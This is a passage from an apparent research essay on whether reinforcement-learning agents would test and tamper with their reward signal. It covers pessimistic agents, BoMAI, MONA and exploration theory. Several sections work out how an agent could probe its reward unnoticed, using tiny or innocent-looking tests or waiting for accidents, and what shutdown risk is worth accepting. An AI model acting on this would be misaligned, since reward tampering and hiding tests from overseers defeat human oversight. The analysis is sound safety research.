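Cohen's objection that dogmatic agents would be less competent applies to this shortcut. He also raised this objection in a discussion under the forum post *What is process-based RL?*. In the camera example, the loss in performance depends on p. Suppose 10,000 days remain after the test. At p = 0.5, an agent that tests expects a total reward of about 8,000, while one that takes the distal model for granted earns about 6,000. At p = 0.01, the figures are 6,040 and just over 6,000, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

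Developers who want high reward would therefore notice the shortcut when the rival hypotheses are about equally plausible, but might never notice it when one of them is very unlikely. An agent that had learned to value information in the first case would probably value it in the second too, since the same calculation applies to both. This makes Cohen's expectation reasonable for agents that face many unfamiliar problems. A designer who managed to exempt one improbable hypothesis from investigation would probably lose very little performance.

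### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and colleagues list risk aversion among the approaches that might prevent an agent from interfering with its reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a detailed version. Like an ordinary Bayesian agent, its agent starts with a prior over a large set of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule, but it uses the resulting posterior differently.

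The agent ranks its models from most to least probable and keeps them in that order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. It then chooses the plan for which that figure is highest.

In the camera example, suppose p is 0.5 and β is 0.95, so the set contains both models. Tampering earns nothing if the distal model is true, so the agent values it at zero. Doing the task for all H + 1 days earns 0.6(H + 1) under either model. Testing first and then choosing the better option earns H if the proximal model is true and 0.6H if the distal model is true. The agent counts only the lower figure, 0.6H, which is 0.6 less than it would get from doing the task every day.

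This shortfall is the same for every H, so no horizon is long enough to make the test worthwhile. An ordinary Bayesian agent would run the same test if it had more than three days to benefit from the answer. Cohen and Hutter make this comparison informally, arguing that a pure Bayesian agent would benefit from experimenting with control of its reward, while a sufficiently pessimistic one would see that the benign model assigns a low value to the attempt.

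The protection depends on the distal model staying in the set. If an accident blocked the camera and raised p to 0.97, an agent with β = 0.95 would keep only the proximal model and start tampering. The agent needs a higher β to keep other discouraging models in the set.

#### The guarantee

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, such as the agent taking control of its camera. Consider a model that agrees with the true one until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can favour the true model over this one. If the agent's set of models includes this one, any plan that begins by causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will do something else.

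Let w be the agent's prior probability for the true model, and let c be the prior probability of the gloomy model divided by w. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is then at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw).

Suppose, with invented figures, that w is 0.001 and c is 0.01. β would then have to be 0.9999999 to guarantee a 99 per cent chance that the agent never causes E. A lower β is enough if the agent first observes a long period of safe behaviour that raises w, the probability of the true model. If w rose to 0.5, a β of 0.99995 would be enough.

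The theorem can apply even if designers can't describe E or recognise it when it happens. The agent's class of models must contain both the true model and the gloomy one. It can contain the gloomy one only if a program can work out whether E has happened while staying within the class's limits on time and memory.

#### The mentor

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who could be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. It estimates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. If the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the next action. It also defers to the mentor when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

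Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls towards zero. The safety theorem does not cover the mentor's own actions. If the mentor hung paper in front of the camera, the act would no longer be unprecedented, and the agent could learn from the result.

The agent can do better than its mentor in some cases. Suppose heads always earns 1 and tails always earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, averaging 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time. They expect that a pessimistic agent would also outperform people at complex tasks, because people often fail to use patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. This argument is informal. The proven guarantee is only that the agent will match the mentor in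 the limit, with no bound on how long that takes.

#### What pessimism costs

The agent refuses useful experiments for the same reason it refuses dangerous ones. If the example involved a new medical treatment instead of tampering, and the treatment earned 1.0 if it worked and nothing if it didn't, the agent would not spend a day on a conclusive trial, even at p = 0.5. It would give up an expected 0.2 a day indefinitely, unless the mentor happened to run the trial. A lower β would allow more experiments but weaken the safety guarantee.

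Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 that found extreme pessimism in learners more harmful than helpful. Their own design is less extreme because it ignores improbable models, but it is feasible to compute only when the class of models is very simple. Cohen said on Hear This Idea that he was trying to make pessimistic reinforcement learning work in practice with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and how uncertain that estimate is. He was having trouble making the programs efficient, and something was not working.

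Premise 2 does not follow from the ability to form and weigh hypotheses, because the pessimistic agent can have the same models and probabilities as an agent that tests its reward and still never find the test worthwhile. Cohen and Hutter are careful about applying this result to reward tampering, and say that people should demand more rigour from a reassuring argument than from a worrying one.

### Hypotheses without a goal

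A pessimistic agent still pursues reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a system without that goal, called Scientist AI. It would generate theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer, but it would not act to achieve any outcome.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives an updated account of the design. Bengio and his co-authors are building the system at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system), and they want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

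The system has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to statements. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it checks what the generator produces. Developers would train the system on text they have rewritten to show who made each claim. For example, "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a certain person said so, which is true even though the claim is false.

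Developers would also have to keep information about the consequences of the estimator's predictions out of its training, a condition Fornasiere and colleagues call consequence invariance. If a forecast moved a market, for example, training could correct the forecast for inaccuracy but could not favour it for making anyone richer. The condition rules out standard reinforcement learning.

Such a system could satisfy premise 1 and still fail premise 2. Fornasiere and colleagues consider two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Scientist AI would simply average their predictions, because nothing in its design drives it to find out which theory is right. If someone asked it about the camera example at p = 0.5, it could report an even chance that tampering would earn the agent 1.0. The formula for the value of information requires a quantity u to maximise, and Scientist AI is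 supposed to have none.

It is less clear whether developers can build the estimator. The work is still under way, and Fornasiere and colleagues give a non-technical overview of the plan, without experimental results. They acknowledge that training might give the estimator unintended preferences. They expect these to be easier to discover because the system must state its causal reasoning in words, but they have not yet tested this.

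Predictions that affect what they predict create another difficulty. Suppose that if a system forecasts a 90 per cent chance of a bank failing, customers will withdraw their money and the bank will probably fail, but if it forecasts a 10 per cent chance, the bank will probably survive. Both forecasts could be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to give. A system that chose between them could influence whether the bank fails.

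Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the estimator, for each answer it could give, what the probability would be if it gave that answer. If more than one answer would match the probability that would result from giving it, a rule that ignores consequences would choose among them, for example by picking the least committal answer about the future. They say ensuring accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

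People could also supply the missing goal. Someone who wanted to control a reward signal could ask the system which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, run it herself and report the result. Fornasiere and colleagues recognise that people could misuse the system and would restrict access. Public users could ask only factual questions, and none about how agents behave, while another copy of the system would block questions whose answers were likely to cause harm. These restrictions would have to work against users with strong reasons to get around them.

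The same temptation exists for legitimate uses. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* discusses an older proposal for AI that works like Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user. The essay objects that such tools tend to become agents, because a system that can act is more useful and can choose what data to learn from. With p = 0.5 in the camera example, a system that can run the test and act on the answer eventually averages 0.8 a day, while one that can only average over the two models stays at 0.6. If the uncertain option were a new drug instead of tampering, a company would have an obvious reason to want the first system. Human researchers could recover much of the difference by running the trials that Scientist AI does not, but they would be slower and would have to decide themselves which trials were worth running.

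## When an experiment is cheap enough to run

In the camera example so far, the agent has lost one day's reward by running the paper test, and nobody has objected to the paper. Premise 4 assumes that a test with such a small loss is usually available, and that both models predict the loss will be small. Both predictions matter because the agent doesn't yet know which model is true. If the distal model predicted that the test would wreck the agent, an agent that gave that model a 99 per cent probability would not run the test, even if the proximal model predicted no harm.

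### Four kinds of cost

While it runs a test, the agent gives up the reward it would otherwise have earned, which is 0.6 in the example.

A test also takes time. Suppose the agent could continue its task while waiting 30 days for a result. It would lose no reward, but it would have 30 fewer days to use the answer. If it counted only the next 31 days, it would expect to gain 0.4p, one day's benefit.

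Some tests could do irreversible damage. A test with paper is harmless, but to learn whether its reward depends on a particular memory cell, an agent might have to open the computer it runs on. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that an agent already almost certain of maximal reward would be less inclined to do unprecedented things, such as breaking apart its computer, because it might lose its ability to act. In exploration theory, a "trap" is a situation from which an agent can never recover its former prospects.

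People are the remaining source of cost. If they notice the test, they may repair the camera, retrain the agent or switch it off.

The reward and time lost to an experiment are usually small compared with a long future. Damage or shutdown can end that future, so an agent with a longer horizon has more to lose from them.

### Why a capable agent might find a cheap test

Cohen thinks premise 4 is very likely to hold because a brilliant agent can usually devise a cheap experiment. Testing is expensive only if none of the agent's possible actions would be a cheap test, and Cohen argues that anyone who claims this needs to support it for the particular setting. He doubts that human operators could block every cheap experiment available to an agent much cleverer than they are. An operator who locked away the paper would still have to consider the lens cap, the lighting, the camera angle, the cable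 and the character-recognition program.

The argument is weaker for an agent with few available actions. One of the podcast's hosts pointed out that a chess program with about 20 possible moves might find it hard to learn whether people were giving it rewards. Cohen, who had raised the chess player as an exception to premise 3, agreed that experimenting would be tricky for it. It might have to use pawn moves to send a message to the people watching, and those moves could lose it the game.

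A test can also be impossible. Cohen describes an agent that stops seeing its rewards at some point but still tries to maximise them. It would learn nothing from hanging up the paper, because it would never see the reward that followed. He treats an impossible test as one of infinite cost, so premise 4 fails for this agent.

An agent that cannot test which model is true could still tamper. Its best plan is to maximise the average of the rewards the two models predict. If it has the resources, it can hang up a sheet reading 1.0, guard it, and keep doing its task. It then expects 1.0 a day if the proximal model is true and 0.6 if the distal model is true, or 0.6 + 0.4p on average, which is the same as it would expect after a free and conclusive test. An agent that can act on both models at once therefore doesn't need to find out which is right. Removing the test prevents tampering only when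 tampering would take too much away from the task.

Cohen expects few developers to build such an agent without a special reason, because an agent that keeps learning from its rewards is more useful.

### The risk of shutdown

Suppose the test carries a probability q that someone will switch the agent off permanently. If the agent does its task throughout, it earns 0.6(H + 1), where H is again the number of days left after the test. If it runs the test, it expects

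(1 − q)(0.6 + 0.4p)H.

As H grows, the one day's reward that the agent gave up matters less and less. The test can then pay only if the agent's expected daily reward afterwards, reduced by the chance of shutdown, is still above 0.6. This requires

q < 0.4p / (0.6 + 0.4p).

For p = 0.01, the limit is 0.66 per cent. For p = 0.5, it is 25 per cent.

A longer horizon cannot make a test worthwhile if the risk of shutdown is above the limit, because doubling the horizon doubles both what the agent gains from knowing the answer and what it loses in a shutdown. Even below the limit, the risk means the agent needs much longer to make up for what it loses by testing. At p = 0.01, it needs more than 150 days after the test if there is no risk of shutdown, more than 612 days if q is 0.5 per cent, and nearly 1,600 days if q is 0.6 per cent. If q is 0.7 per cent, a million years would not be enough.

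Discounting works in a similar way. An agent with a daily discount factor γ values a reward n days away at γⁿ times its face value. If there is no risk of shutdown and the future has no fixed end, the test pays when

γ(0.6 + 0.4p) > 0.6.

For p = 0.01, γ must be above about 0.9934. An agent with that discount factor values a reward a year away at about 9 per cent of one today.

The discounting agent loses a share 1 − γ of its total by waiting a day, just as the other agent loses an expected share q to shutdown. The limits on 1 − γ and q are therefore the same.

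| Probability of the proximal model | Highest shutdown risk worth taking | Lowest daily discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 in 33 | 2.0% | 0.980 |
| 0.01 | 0.66% | 0.9934 |
| 1 in 32,769 | 0.002% | 0.99998 |

The middle column assumes no discounting and an unlimited horizon, while the last assumes no risk of shutdown. If an agent discounts future reward and also risks shutdown, the experiment is worth running only if (1 − q)γ is greater than 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4p). With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.999, the agent could accept a shutdown risk of up to about 0.56 per cent.

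Many agents act far more often than once a day, so the length of a test in steps matters too. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step and no risk of shutdown, the test is worth running only if it takes at most 6 steps at p = 0.01, or at most 287 at p = 0.5. Cohen makes this exception for short-sighted agents. How short-sighted an agent must be for the exception to apply depends on how plausible it finds the proximal model and how quickly it can test that model.

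### Visible tests

Cohen's account of how people would respond suggests that q could be large. When a host asked whether an agent might interfere with its reward without taking over the world, Cohen replied that people would make a fuss and turn it off. He later doubted that less advanced agents would do serious harm, because people would shut them off if they did anything that looked bad.

Hanging paper in front of the camera also looks bad to people. If they respond by switching the agent off, the agent loses its future reward, so an agent that thinks the proximal model is unlikely should not run the test. If they tolerate the paper, the agent gives up little reward by running the test, but it has less reason to seize power to protect its reward.

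This dilemma does not arise if people tolerate a brief test but not lasting interference. An owner who finds paper over the lens once may take it down, but she will probably switch off an agent that keeps the lens covered. This difference is plausible in a home or an ordinary office, where nobody is looking for reward tampering. It is less plausible in a laboratory whose staff treat any interference with the reward signal as an emergency, because at p = 0.01 even a 1 per cent chance of permanent shutdown is too high.

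The threat of shutdown also makes the test result less valuable. The calculation so far assumes that the agent can tamper every day once it knows that tampering works. Suppose instead that it would get away with this with probability s and earn nothing otherwise. After a positive test, it would expect s a day from tampering and 0.6 from its task. If s is below 0.6, it would return to its task whatever the result, so the test is worthless. If s is 0.7 and p is 0.5, the test adds 0.05 a day instead of 0.2, and the highest shutdown risk worth taking falls from 25 per cent to about 8 per cent.

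An agent too weak to protect its gains therefore has little reason to look for them. If it expects to become more capable, it may do better to wait before investigating.

### Less conspicuous evidence

An agent could make its test so small that nobody would notice. If the character-recognition program reads every digit correctly and the reward has no noise, changing the reading by 0.01 settles the question as surely as changing it by 0.3. Noise makes small tests less informative. Suppose rewards vary around their predicted value with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the agent changes the camera's reading by d. If the proximal model is true, each test raises the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour by an average of

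d² / (2 × 0.05²).

To get from a probability of 1 per cent to the 60 per cent at which tampering becomes worthwhile, the agent's log-odds must rise by about 5. This takes about 10 tests with a change of 0.05 and about 250 with a change of 0.01. Because a change five times smaller requires 25 times as many tests, it makes the agent safer only if the chance of detection per test falls by a factor of more than 25. If each of the 250 tests had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing shutdown, the combined risk would be about 0.25 per cent. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about 2.5 per cent, well above the limit for p = 0.01.

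The agent could also choose a test with an innocent explanation. For example, a cleaning robot has a good reason to wipe the camera's lens, and its cloth blocks the view for a second. If the robot checks its reward during that second, it has run an experiment that looks just like cleaning. To plan such a test, an agent must predict what people will find suspicious. An agent that is bad at this may get caught, even if it is good at everything else, and that would at least warn its owners.

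Accidents can provide the same evidence at no risk. A label might fall across the lens, or the character-recognition program might read a 6 as an 8. Suppose such an accident happens on one day in a thousand. At p = 0.01, an agent that waits for one loses an expected 0.004 per day, or about 4 in total. If the agent has 10,000 days ahead of it and a deliberate test carries a 0.1 per cent risk of shutdown, the expected loss from the test is about 6.6, including the lost day, so the agent should wait.

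The agent can learn from the accident, however, only if it knows what was on the box at the time. When it hangs up the paper itself, it knows that the camera is no longer reading the box. But if the program misreads a digit, the agent may see only the wrong number and the matching reward, which is consistent with both models. It would need a second view of the box or a later report of the fault to tell the models apart. If designers noticed an equipment failure, they could also discard the rewards from that period.

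An agent that already knows how its reward is produced, perhaps because it has opened the file containing its reward program, can skip the test. This supports Cohen's conclusion but makes premise 4 unnecessary. It also removes the warning that a clumsy experiment might have provided.

These possibilities make it likely that an advanced agent working among people and machines for years could get evidence while giving up little reward. The argument is weaker for an agent under close observation, especially one that assigns the proximal model a probability of 1 per cent or less.

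### When the best answer is not worth finding

Even a safe test may not be worth running if the agent already has a good enough option. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy studied this situation in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2022). A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, and satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough.

Suppose a player has 1,000 plays and an unlimited supply of machines. Each machine pays a fixed amount, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which she can learn only by playing it. On average, she needs 10 tries to find a machine that pays at least 0.9, 100 tries for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. If she stays with the first machine that meets a fixed standard, her best standard is about 0.97. She finds such a machine after about 32 tries on average and can expect a total of about 969.

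Thompson sampling, a common learning method, does much worse here. At each play, it chooses each machine with the probability that the machine is the best. Since some untried machine is almost certainly better than those it has tried, it always moves on to a new one and earns only about 500. Russo and Van Roy proposed a version that aims for a near-optimal option that takes less information to identify.

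The same reasoning applies to tampering. If the agent's ordinary task earns 0.99 a day instead of 0.6, tampering can add at most 0.01 a day. At p = 0.01, the test is worthwhile only if more than 9,900 days remain afterwards, compared with 150 before, and the highest shutdown risk worth taking falls from 0.66 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Designers could therefore discourage tests by rewarding ordinary work generously. But if nearly everything the agent does earns 0.99, it can learn little from its rewards about how to do its job better.

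This kind of satisficing also depends on limited time. With a million plays, the player's best standard rises to 0.999, and she should try about 1,000 machines to find one that meets it. An agent that counts rewards over a million years has reason to pursue very small improvements, provided the search does not put its future at risk.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies how language models handle a related choice, the economist Martin Weitzman's "Pandora's Box" problem. An agent faces several closed boxes and knows how likely each is to contain various rewards. It pays for each box it opens, and must decide which to open and when to stop and take the best reward found. If the best so far is 0.6, opening a last box that has a 1 per cent chance of containing 1.0 is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.004. The paper gives the model explicit prior probabilities, which lead it to reason about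 the decision and find the best action. An agent that wondered about its own reward would have to estimate those probabilities itself, along with the chance that someone would switch it off.

### BoMAI's sealed room

Designers who cannot make every test costly could instead limit how far ahead the agent looks. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a theoretical agent of this kind, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

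BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it displays text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to open the door, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the reward for any remaining steps is zero. A time limit ends the episode if the operator doesn't press the button.

The agent counts only the rewards of the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all those rewards, so gaining power outside the room would not help it. Cohen told Hear This Idea that a well-engineered version would probably break premise 5, because the agent could not take over the world before the episode ended. He suggested adding detectors that would end the episode early if information seemed at risk of leaking.

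Short episodes also discourage tests. If each step were like a day in the camera example, an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent with 100-step episodes would run the paper test at p = 0.5 but not at p = 0.01. BoMAI would not run it in either case, because whenever it chooses its own actions, it treats its most probable world model as true (certainty equivalence).

#### Who does the exploring

A human mentor, separate from the operator, explores on BoMAI's behalf. Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor by letting the mentor choose every action. It then hands the episode to the mentor with a probability proportional to that amount, capped at 1. Because the mentor decides which experiments to run, BoMAI can't use exploration to investigate its own reward unless the mentor happens to choose experiments that do so.

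Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's role shrinks over time. Let eᵢ be the probability that BoMAI hands over episode i. Let E be its initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, and let w and v be its prior probabilities for the true world model and the mentor's true policy. If η is the constant that converts expected learning into a probability, the expected sum of eᵢ² over all episodes is at most

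ηE / (wv).

The proof relies on the agent having only a finite amount to learn. The expected learning in an episode is at least the probability of exploring times the expected gain from exploring. Since that probability is proportional to the gain, the product is proportional to eᵢ². If infinitely many episodes had a substantial chance of exploration, the total expected learning would be infinite, which contradicts the finite amount there is to learn.

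The bound can still allow a lot of exploration. With invented values of η = 1, E = 10 and w = v = 0.01, the bound is 100,000. This would allow up to 10 million episodes, on average, in which the agent had at least a 10 per cent chance of calling the mentor.

A second theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as its mentor would. Cohen and colleagues speculate that it would do far better, for much the same reason Cohen and Hutter gave for the pessimistic agent. Both theorems assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses. To meet that assumption, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives, so nobody could run it.

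#### What the room leaves open

Under a further assumption, which Cohen and colleagues examined empirically, BoMAI's world model eventually includes the fact that intervening outside the room has no effect on its reward. The proof needs a prior that limits how much information a world model can store. This safety result applies to the long run, so the physical room has to provide the protection until then.

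BoMAI could still tamper with its reward inside the room, for example by persuading the operator to type 1 for a bad answer. Cohen considers this bad but not disastrous, because the agent has no reason to influence what the operator does after leaving. Developers could then adjust the system until its answers were useful.

BoMAI plans for only one episode at a time, but it can learn from every past episode. An accident in one episode could therefore raise the probability it assigns to the proximal model in all later ones.

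The design also makes the agent less useful to others, because it cannot act in the world and can help them only through what the operator understands and carries out of the room. Cohen expects that, without regulation, few developers would bother to set it up.

If designers shorten the horizon without a sealed room, the agent may also be able to tamper with the clock that marks the horizon. Suppose it counts rewards until the clock signals that an hour has passed, but it could disable the clock in an hour and a half. Cohen warned that designers should then ask how long breaking the clock would take, which might be much less time than seizing power.

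### Approval from an overseer

A very short horizon makes an agent bad at tasks whose early steps pay off only later. *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a remedy called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises the expected value of

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without waiting to see how things turn out. If she rewarded the agent for later results, it would again gain from planning for them.

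Suppose the overseer adds 0.2 for doing the task in the camera example and nothing for testing or tampering. The agent expects 0.8 from the task and nothing from the test, so it does the task. It ignores any reward it could earn after the test, whatever p is. Tampering, however, earns an expected p immediately, so the agent would tamper if p were above 0.8. *MONA* accepts this danger because it treats single-step reward hacking as easier to address than multi-step schemes. The agent might also be able to tamper, in a single step, with the physical process that delivers the approval.

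The paper tests MONA in three settings, two of which use language models on two-step tasks. The third is a grid world in which an agent earns reward for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode once it sees a box go in. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in more. With MONA, it pushed in a single box as intended. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, and the overseer gives no approval for it, so the MONA agent has no reason to do it.

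With this protection, the agent loses any good plan whose early steps the overseer fails to appreciate. The overseer also has to evaluate individual actions, which could take a lot of work in a long task. Developers can recover some of the agent's foresight by letting it optimise over several steps, but this brings back the incentive to experiment. At p = 0.5, with the same task bonus of 0.2, a window of 10 days would be just long enough to make the paper test worthwhile.

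## What exploration theory proves about agents in unknown environments

In the camera example, the agent experiments only when it expects to gain more reward from the answer than it gives up by running the experiment. Researchers have also designed agents that follow a rule to experiment even when they don't expect to gain from it, and have proved that some of these agents eventually act well in every environment in a very large class. If no agent could become highly capable without such a rule, a highly capable agent would eventually test where its reward comes from, even if it thought the proximal model was very unlikely.

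### Two slot machines

Suppose a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Machine A gives 1 point two-thirds of the time and machine B gives 1 point one-third of the time, but she does not know these odds.

A greedy player tries each machine once and then always plays the one with the higher average. With probability 1/9, machine A pays nothing on its first play and machine B pays 1. B's average can then fall but never reach zero, so she never returns to A and loses an average of a third of a point per play. Three common rules prevent this.

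In ε-greedy exploration, the player picks a machine at random on a small fraction of plays. If the fraction is 10 per cent, she soon discovers that A is better, but she keeps playing B 5 per cent of the time and loses about 17 points in every 1,000 plays. She can reduce this loss by exploring with probability 1/t on play t. This probability falls towards zero, but she still explores infinitely often.

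An optimistic player adds a bonus to each machine's average, and the bonus shrinks as she plays that machine more. One standard bonus is √(2 ln t / n) for a machine she has played n times out of t total plays. If A has averaged 0.65 over 80 plays and B has averaged 0.35 over 20, adding the bonus gives about 0.99 for A and 1.03 for B, so she plays B next.

Thompson sampling goes back to 1933 work on choosing medical treatments. The player keeps a probability distribution over each machine's payout rate, draws one rate from each distribution and plays the machine with the higher draw. After the unlucky start that ruins the greedy player, a Thompson player who began with uniform distributions still has a 1/6 chance of choosing A. As she gathers evidence, she draws a higher rate for B than for A less often, so she explores less without needing a preset schedule.

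Theorists compare such rules by their regret, the expected reward a player gives up by not knowing the best policy from the start. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) state in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that worst-case regret over T plays of K machines grows at least in proportion to √(KT), and that Thompson sampling achieves the optimal rate. With two machines, √(KT) rises from about 45 at 1,000 plays to about 1,400 at a million, so the loss per play falls by a factor of about 32.

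### When mistakes are permanent

An agent choosing between two slot machines loses only one play when it picks the worse one, and it can still choose either machine next time. Most exploration theory for richer environments also assumes that no choice permanently removes an option. It usually deals with Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and assumes that they are ergodic, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an environment contains no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake.

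The regret bounds depend on the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. For a Markov decision process with S states and A actions, the worst-case bound over T time steps is proportional to √(DSAT), where D, the diameter, measures how long it can take to get from one state to another. D is infinite if any state is a trap, meaning that no policy can leave it.

No exploration rule can guarantee low regret in every environment if mistakes can be permanent. For example, an agent might have to choose between two identical doors, where one leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other leads to no reward, and the agent can't go back. Whatever rule it uses, it will pick the wrong door with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two possible arrangements. Its expected regret in that arrangement is at least T/2 after T steps, so regret grows linearly with time.

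Theorists therefore turned to a weaker standard for general environments. Let V*(h) be the highest expected discounted reward available after a history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V^π(h) be what the agent's policy π achieves from the same point. The agent is asymptotically optimal if the shortfall

V*(h) − V^π(h)

tends to zero as the history grows, in every environment of the class. In the strong version, this happens with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the shortfall, averaged over all steps so far, tends to zero. A player who deliberately tries B on plays 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on meets the weak standard with her slot machines, but not the strong one, because her prospects dip again before each of those plays.

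An agent can make any mistake it can't undo and still meet this standard, since V* measures the best that is still possible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives zero reward whatever it does afterwards. This agent is asymptotically optimal because no policy could do better after that step.

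### Why a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has a different kind of guarantee. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it maximises expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by its prior. An agent can have the highest possible average and still do badly in a particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would also be strongly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau showed in papers of 2010 and 2013 that it is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

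Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has two actions. The first always earns 0.5. The second earns nothing until some step i and 1 from then on, or else it never earns anything. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and each i, counting from 0, a probability of

1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2)).

Its discount factor is 0.9 per step.

The second action has a 1 in 4 chance of paying at the start. If the agent tries it once and then keeps whichever action is better, its expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59. Never trying it is worth 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent explores.

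Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and earns nothing. The probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is now worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The first action gives no evidence about the second, so this limit stays where it is and the agent never tries again. With these numbers, a single failure at step 9 or later is enough to end exploration for good. If the second action begins to pay at step 1,000, the agent will still earn 0.5 forever when it could have earned 1.

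The agent reasoned correctly. It accepted a small chance of missing something in exchange for a reliable reward, and in this environment it did miss something. AIXI learns to accurately predict the results of the actions it takes, but it can stay wrong forever about actions it avoids.

### A prior that forbids every departure

Orseau's result leaves open the possibility that AIXI usually explores enough. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that with an unlucky prior it might not explore at all. They call this the dogmatic prior, because it makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy by leading it to expect a bad outcome if it deviates.

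Take any policy π that a computer program could follow, and let ξ be an ordinary Bayesian mixture of the kind AIXI uses. Now add an environment ν that behaves just like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent departs from π, ν gives it zero reward forever. For a small number ε, the dogmatic mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The theory allows the weights to add up to less than 1, so what matters is their ratio. The odds are 1 to ε in favour of ν, and they never change while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ predict exactly the same things. If the agent departs from π, it expects nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the departure is worth at most

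ε / (1 + ε).

This is less than ε, so as long as the agent expects more than ε from following π, its only optimal action is the one π prescribes.

In the camera example, let π be the policy of doing the task every day, which earns 0.6, and let ε be 0.5. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that any departure from π ruins it. Even if the paper test would otherwise lead to perfect reward forever, trying it is worth at most 1/3, which is less than 0.6, so the agent keeps doing the task regardless of its horizon. It can do so indefinitely without seeing any evidence against that hypothesis.

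A similar gloomy model can restrain the pessimistic agent even if the model has only a tiny probability, because that agent plans for the worst case. An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over its models, so the gloomy one needs a large share of the prior to have the same effect.

Such a prior needs only a small change in the programming language that defines description length. With ε = 0.1, programs written for the ordinary language need at most 4 extra bits in the dogmatic one. An agent that only predicts a sequence eventually sees enough data to outweigh a difference of that size, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never collect that data. Leike and Hutter say that researchers should regard such languages as unnatural, but add that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to classes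 of environments that do not contain the mixture ξ. It gives every environment a twin that punishes departures from a given policy, and weights the twin much more heavily than the original.

A few agents are immune to the threat of later ruin. An agent that counts only the next reward ignores that threat. In ergodic Markov decision processes, a Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon keeps growing is strongly asymptotically optimal, because every setback is temporary and the agent looks far enough ahead to recover from it.

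A Bayes-optimal agent perfectly weighs the risks and benefits of learning, as premise 2 requires, but it may still never run an experiment. Cohen's argument therefore also needs premises 3 and 4: the agent must find the proximal model plausible and expect to lose little by running the test. An agent with the dogmatic prior violates premise 4 because it assigns most of its probability to a world where the test would be disastrous.

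Leike and Hutter proved that such priors exist, but this is not evidence that training would produce one. To build one deliberately, designers would have to supply the policy π. The resulting agent would do what π does and hardly ever improve on it, so designers would gain little over running π directly.

### Agents that explore by design

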